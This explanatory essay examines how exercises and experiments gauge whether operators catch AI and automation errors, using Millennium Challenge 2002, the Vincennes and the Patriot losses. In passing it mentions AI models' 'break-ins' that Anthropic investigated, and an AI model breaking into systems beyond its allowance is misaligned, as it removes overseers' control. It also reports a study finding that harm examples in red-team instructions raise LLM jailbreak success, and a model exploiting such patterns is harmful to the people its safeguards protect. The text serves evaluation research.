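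Experiments with many errors therefore probably overstate *c*, the share of errors that operators correct. The size of the overstatement is unknown because the experiments with doctors and nurses did not vary how often the AI was wrong while keeping everything else the same. It should be largest for an attacker who strikes once a year. An attacker who corrupts dozens of rankings in an hour soon puts the crew in conditions like those in the experiments.

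### Who takes part, and what they have to lose

Students probably do worse than professionals would, at least on tasks that reward experience. The least experienced radiologists did worst when given wrong suggestions, and the cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public did. But the people on duty may be inexperienced too. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), an Army Research Laboratory review written after the 2003 Patriot shootings, reported that the air-defence branch tended to put inexperienced people in key crew positions. A test that used only senior volunteers would have overestimated how well such a unit performed.

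When a person plays the AI, the bias is harder to predict. The experimenter who imitated the drone's AI pilot understood the mission and failed only when the script called for it. A real AI would also make unplanned mistakes, and an attack would be harder to notice among them. But a scripted error may be more convincing than any error a real attacker could cause.

Real stakes can make people perform better or worse than they do in tests. People reviewing code that handles their employer's money might check it more carefully than the volunteers who tested the coding agent did. In a fast emergency, fear and noise are likely to make people perform worse, but researchers can't ethically put participants in real danger to measure by how much.

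### What the red team is told to look for

Testers also shape a result through the instructions they write for the red team. In November 2026, Feffer and colleagues measured this effect in attacks on language models. They took the instructions from five real exercises and had a language model rewrite them to name one of three kinds of harm at one of three levels of detail. The same AI attacker then followed each of the 45 versions, and another model judged whether the answers it obtained would help somebody do harm. About 17 per cent of the attacks succeeded, but the rate varied with the wording:

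| Feature of the instructions | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Short | 18.0% |
| Medium length | 14.9% |
| Long | 19.2% |
| With examples of the harm | 21.7% |
| Without examples | 14.4% |
| With a definition of the harm | 15.1% |
| Without a definition | 18.7% |

Feffer and colleagues suggest that an example gives the attacker a pattern to copy, while a definition may trigger a refusal. Naming a very specific harm often made attacks less successful. On one well-guarded model, broad instructions about physical harm succeeded 13.9 per cent of the time, compared with 5.3 per cent for the most specific ones. For psychological harm, however, the most specific wording worked best.

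The kind of harm named in the instructions affected the success rate nearly as much as the model under attack did. A typical change of harm multiplied the odds of success by about 1.24, and a typical change of model by about 1.31. These changes would raise a success rate of 17 per cent to roughly 20 and 21 per cent respectively.

All the attackers were language models, so the study does not show how much wording affects human red teams. The original five sets of instructions also included examples and definitions, so some feature other than wording could explain the differences. The main patterns reappeared when the researchers used a stronger model as the attacker and as the target.

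They conclude that an exercise cannot rule out harms that its instructions never mentioned. If the dispatch planners had told the red team only to make the aid misrank calls, nobody would have tried flooding the phone lines, and the centre would have looked safer than it was. Readers of an exercise report therefore need to see the instructions as well as the score.

### Millennium Challenge 2002

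Organisers can also narrow an exercise after it has begun. In July and August 2002, the US Joint Forces Command ran Millennium Challenge to assess "rapid decisive operations", a concept for winning wars quickly. The $250 million exercise was set in 2007 and combined 13,500 troops with 42 linked simulations. Blue was the American force, and Paul Van Riper, a Marine lieutenant general, commanded Red, playing a rogue general in an invented Gulf country.

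Van Riper attacked first. His report, *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002), explains that Blue had set a deadline and rejected two attempts to open talks. On the day before the deadline, he rehearsed with about two-thirds of the aircraft he planned to use, and Blue did not react. He sent sensitive orders by courier instead of radio, and his airfields signalled to pilots with lights. Then he launched aircraft, ships and missiles together.

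A retired naval officer with 30 years' experience in surface warfare judged that the attack had destroyed or disabled major warships and amphibious ships. The exercise's control group recorded four ships destroyed, none of them a major warship or an amphibious ship. When it emerged that a flaw in the simulation had stopped Blue from shooting down air-launched missiles, the officer removed every hit from those missiles, which saved one ship.

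The exercise resumed with most of the fleet restored, and Red faced more limits. From 29 July, the exercise director sent orders directly to Red's chief of staff, bypassing Van Riper. The controllers had Red switch on its air-defence radars so that Blue could find and destroy them, and planned to switch off any that survived. They forbade Red to use chemical weapons. When Blue could not muster enough force to take four islands, the controllers scripted a surrender on two of them. They also scripted the location of Van Riper's character each day until his planned death on 9 August, because Blue could not find him.

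General Kernan, who headed the command, defended these decisions at a Pentagon briefing (Department of Defense, *Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned*, 2002). He agreed that Red had sunk the fleet, but said the simulation had put the ships in an unrealistic position. The live ships had to keep to lanes close to the shore, and the software moved the simulated ships to match, although the Navy would normally have fought from over the horizon. Technicians had also switched off the ships' simulated self-defence systems because they kept attacking civilian traffic.

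Time also constrained the exercise, because the transport aircraft were available for only 36 hours. After a real chemical attack, Blue would have waited or gone elsewhere, but in the exercise it could do neither. Kernan called Millennium Challenge an experiment meant to try out ideas and denied that anyone had fixed the result in advance. He conceded that much of Van Riper's criticism was valid from Red's point of view.

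Restoring the ships was legitimate, because sending thousands of troops home after a few days would have wasted most of the exercise, and the opening attack did not prove that a real fleet would have sunk. Scripting was also legitimate for some purposes. Kernan said that one forced raid was about how fast the commander could plan, which can be tested against a scripted enemy. But "rapid decisive operations" was supposed to defeat an opponent who adapts, and a scripted enemy cannot test that. The organisers could have reported the first attack as a result, labelled everything after 29 July as scripted, and later rerun the attack in simulation with the ships offshore and their defences working.

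*Six Rules for Wargaming* (Anderson and Dilegge, 2015) calls Millennium Challenge a "poster child" for how not to design or run a wargame, though Anderson served on the red team and so is not a neutral judge. The command's own final report called the wargame "the most extensive and realistic assessment of our concepts to date".

The public could not read Van Riper's report for 22 years. A researcher asked for it in 2013, and its partial release took eleven years and reviews by five agencies (National Security Archive, 2024). Secrecy biases the public record towards what the people who control release prefer to show. They probably prefer to show successes, although secret files may also hold successful defences that nobody wants an enemy to study.

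### The USS Vincennes

Accidents can be used to check the results of exercises, because the people on duty did not expect a test. The Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) reconstructs what the crew of the Vincennes saw and did. The airliner was in the air for seven minutes, and the captain had less than five to decide whether to fire. His ship was fighting small boats with one of its guns out of action, and it heeled sharply as it turned at 30 knots.

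The crew misread accurate sensor data. One operator requested the aircraft's identification code while the equipment was still set to the area around the airport. He may have picked up a military aircraft's reply there, and announced that the contact was an F-14 fighter. In the last half minute, another operator wrongly reported that the airliner was descending. Three others agreed with him, and the investigators could not tell whether they had reached that view independently. One officer suggested that the contact might be a commercial flight.

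The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, reviewing the investigation, doubted that either mistake decided the outcome, because the aircraft had left an airfield shared with the military, was heading straight for the ship and did not answer warnings. The investigators put more weight on the crew's state of mind. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew* reported that they thought stress, "task fixation and unconscious distortion of data" might have played a major role.

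Most experiments on AI advice instead test whether people notice when the machine is wrong. Aegis was not designed to identify aircraft types, so the Vincennes crew neither followed a wrong recommendation nor rejected a right one. The closest match is the Berlin students who opened all the correct readings but then could not report what they had seen. The agreement among the four crew members has no clear counterpart in the experiments on people working alone. Testers could look for such agreement by having one role-player in a crew misreport a reading and counting how many colleagues repeat the mistake.

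The case also shows that forewarning can mislead a crew. Intelligence reports had led them to expect an attack that weekend, and they mistook an airliner for an attacker. An exercise that counted only missed attacks would have given such a crew a good score, so testers need to include airliners to learn whether a crew would shoot one down.

### The Patriot losses

The Patriot cases are closer to the experiments, because the software made the first mistake. The British inquiry, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (Ministry of Defence, 2004), found that the system had classified a Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait as a missile homing in on the battery's radar. The Patriot crew's training had not focused on recognising false alarms. They had about one minute to decide, and they fired, killing both airmen. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified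 the aircraft as its path changed.

Hawley's review diagnosed automation bias, and the case resembles the experiments with time limits and with advisers described as well tested. But unlike most participants, the Patriot crew had no way to check the software. The Tornado's identification equipment had probably lost power without warning the aircraft's crew. The battery had not loaded the codes for a second identification method. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could not see the wider picture of the airspace. A more sceptical crew might have waited, but it would have had little evidence for overruling the software.

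The red team had to remove the officer's means of checking in the hypothetical harbour, but in Kuwait ordinary faults and delays were enough to leave the crew without theirs. Experiments that always leave the evidence on the screen may therefore overstate *c* for real operations, even when their participants are as prone to automation bias as soldiers are.

The war also shows how a low error rate can mislead. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while nine enemy missiles threatened areas that Patriot was defending. The software's mistakes led crews to shoot down two aircraft, or about one for every 20,000 sorties. At that rate, a test that flew 1,000 friendly aircraft past a battery would most likely have recorded no losses. Yet Hawley counts only eleven engagements by US Patriot units, so two in eleven, or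 18 per cent, hit friendly aircraft.

Earlier tests had found the weaknesses that reappeared in the war. Hawley writes that operational tests had shown the software misclassifying aircraft, but developers did not fully fix the problem and operators' training did not cover it. The Defense Science Board adds that one of the identification systems had performed badly in many training exercises, and it was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. The board recommended giving operators more control and, according to Hawley, training them on confusing scenarios with "unbriefed surprises". Such surprises would also reduce the bias that comes from crews expecting a trick.

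### Newer AI

No published official inquiry seems to have established a comparable failure by operators and a modern AI system in 2025 or 2026. The account of the US military nearly boarding a Chinese ship because of an AI error comes from a news article. Anthropic investigated its models' break-ins itself, and nobody was watching those runs, so they provide little evidence about operators.

Many of the experiments also used old or simulated tools. The AI pilot in Arizona followed hand-written rules, and the radiologists who read mammograms saw suggestions that no AI had made. Newer models make fewer mistakes on ordinary work, so operators will see errors less often and, if the prevalence effect applies, miss a larger share of them. Newer models can also defend a wrong answer fluently. The older experiments may therefore overstate how many of a modern system's errors people would catch. They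 may also overstate how easily an attacker can cause an error, since some newer systems resist attacks that fooled older ones.

A modern inquiry would also be harder. The British investigators could trace the Tornado's classification to overly broad criteria, but a language model's mistake can rarely be traced to a rule. To separate the model's error from the operator's, investigators today would need the material the model had read, its output, and a record of what was on the operator's screen at each moment.
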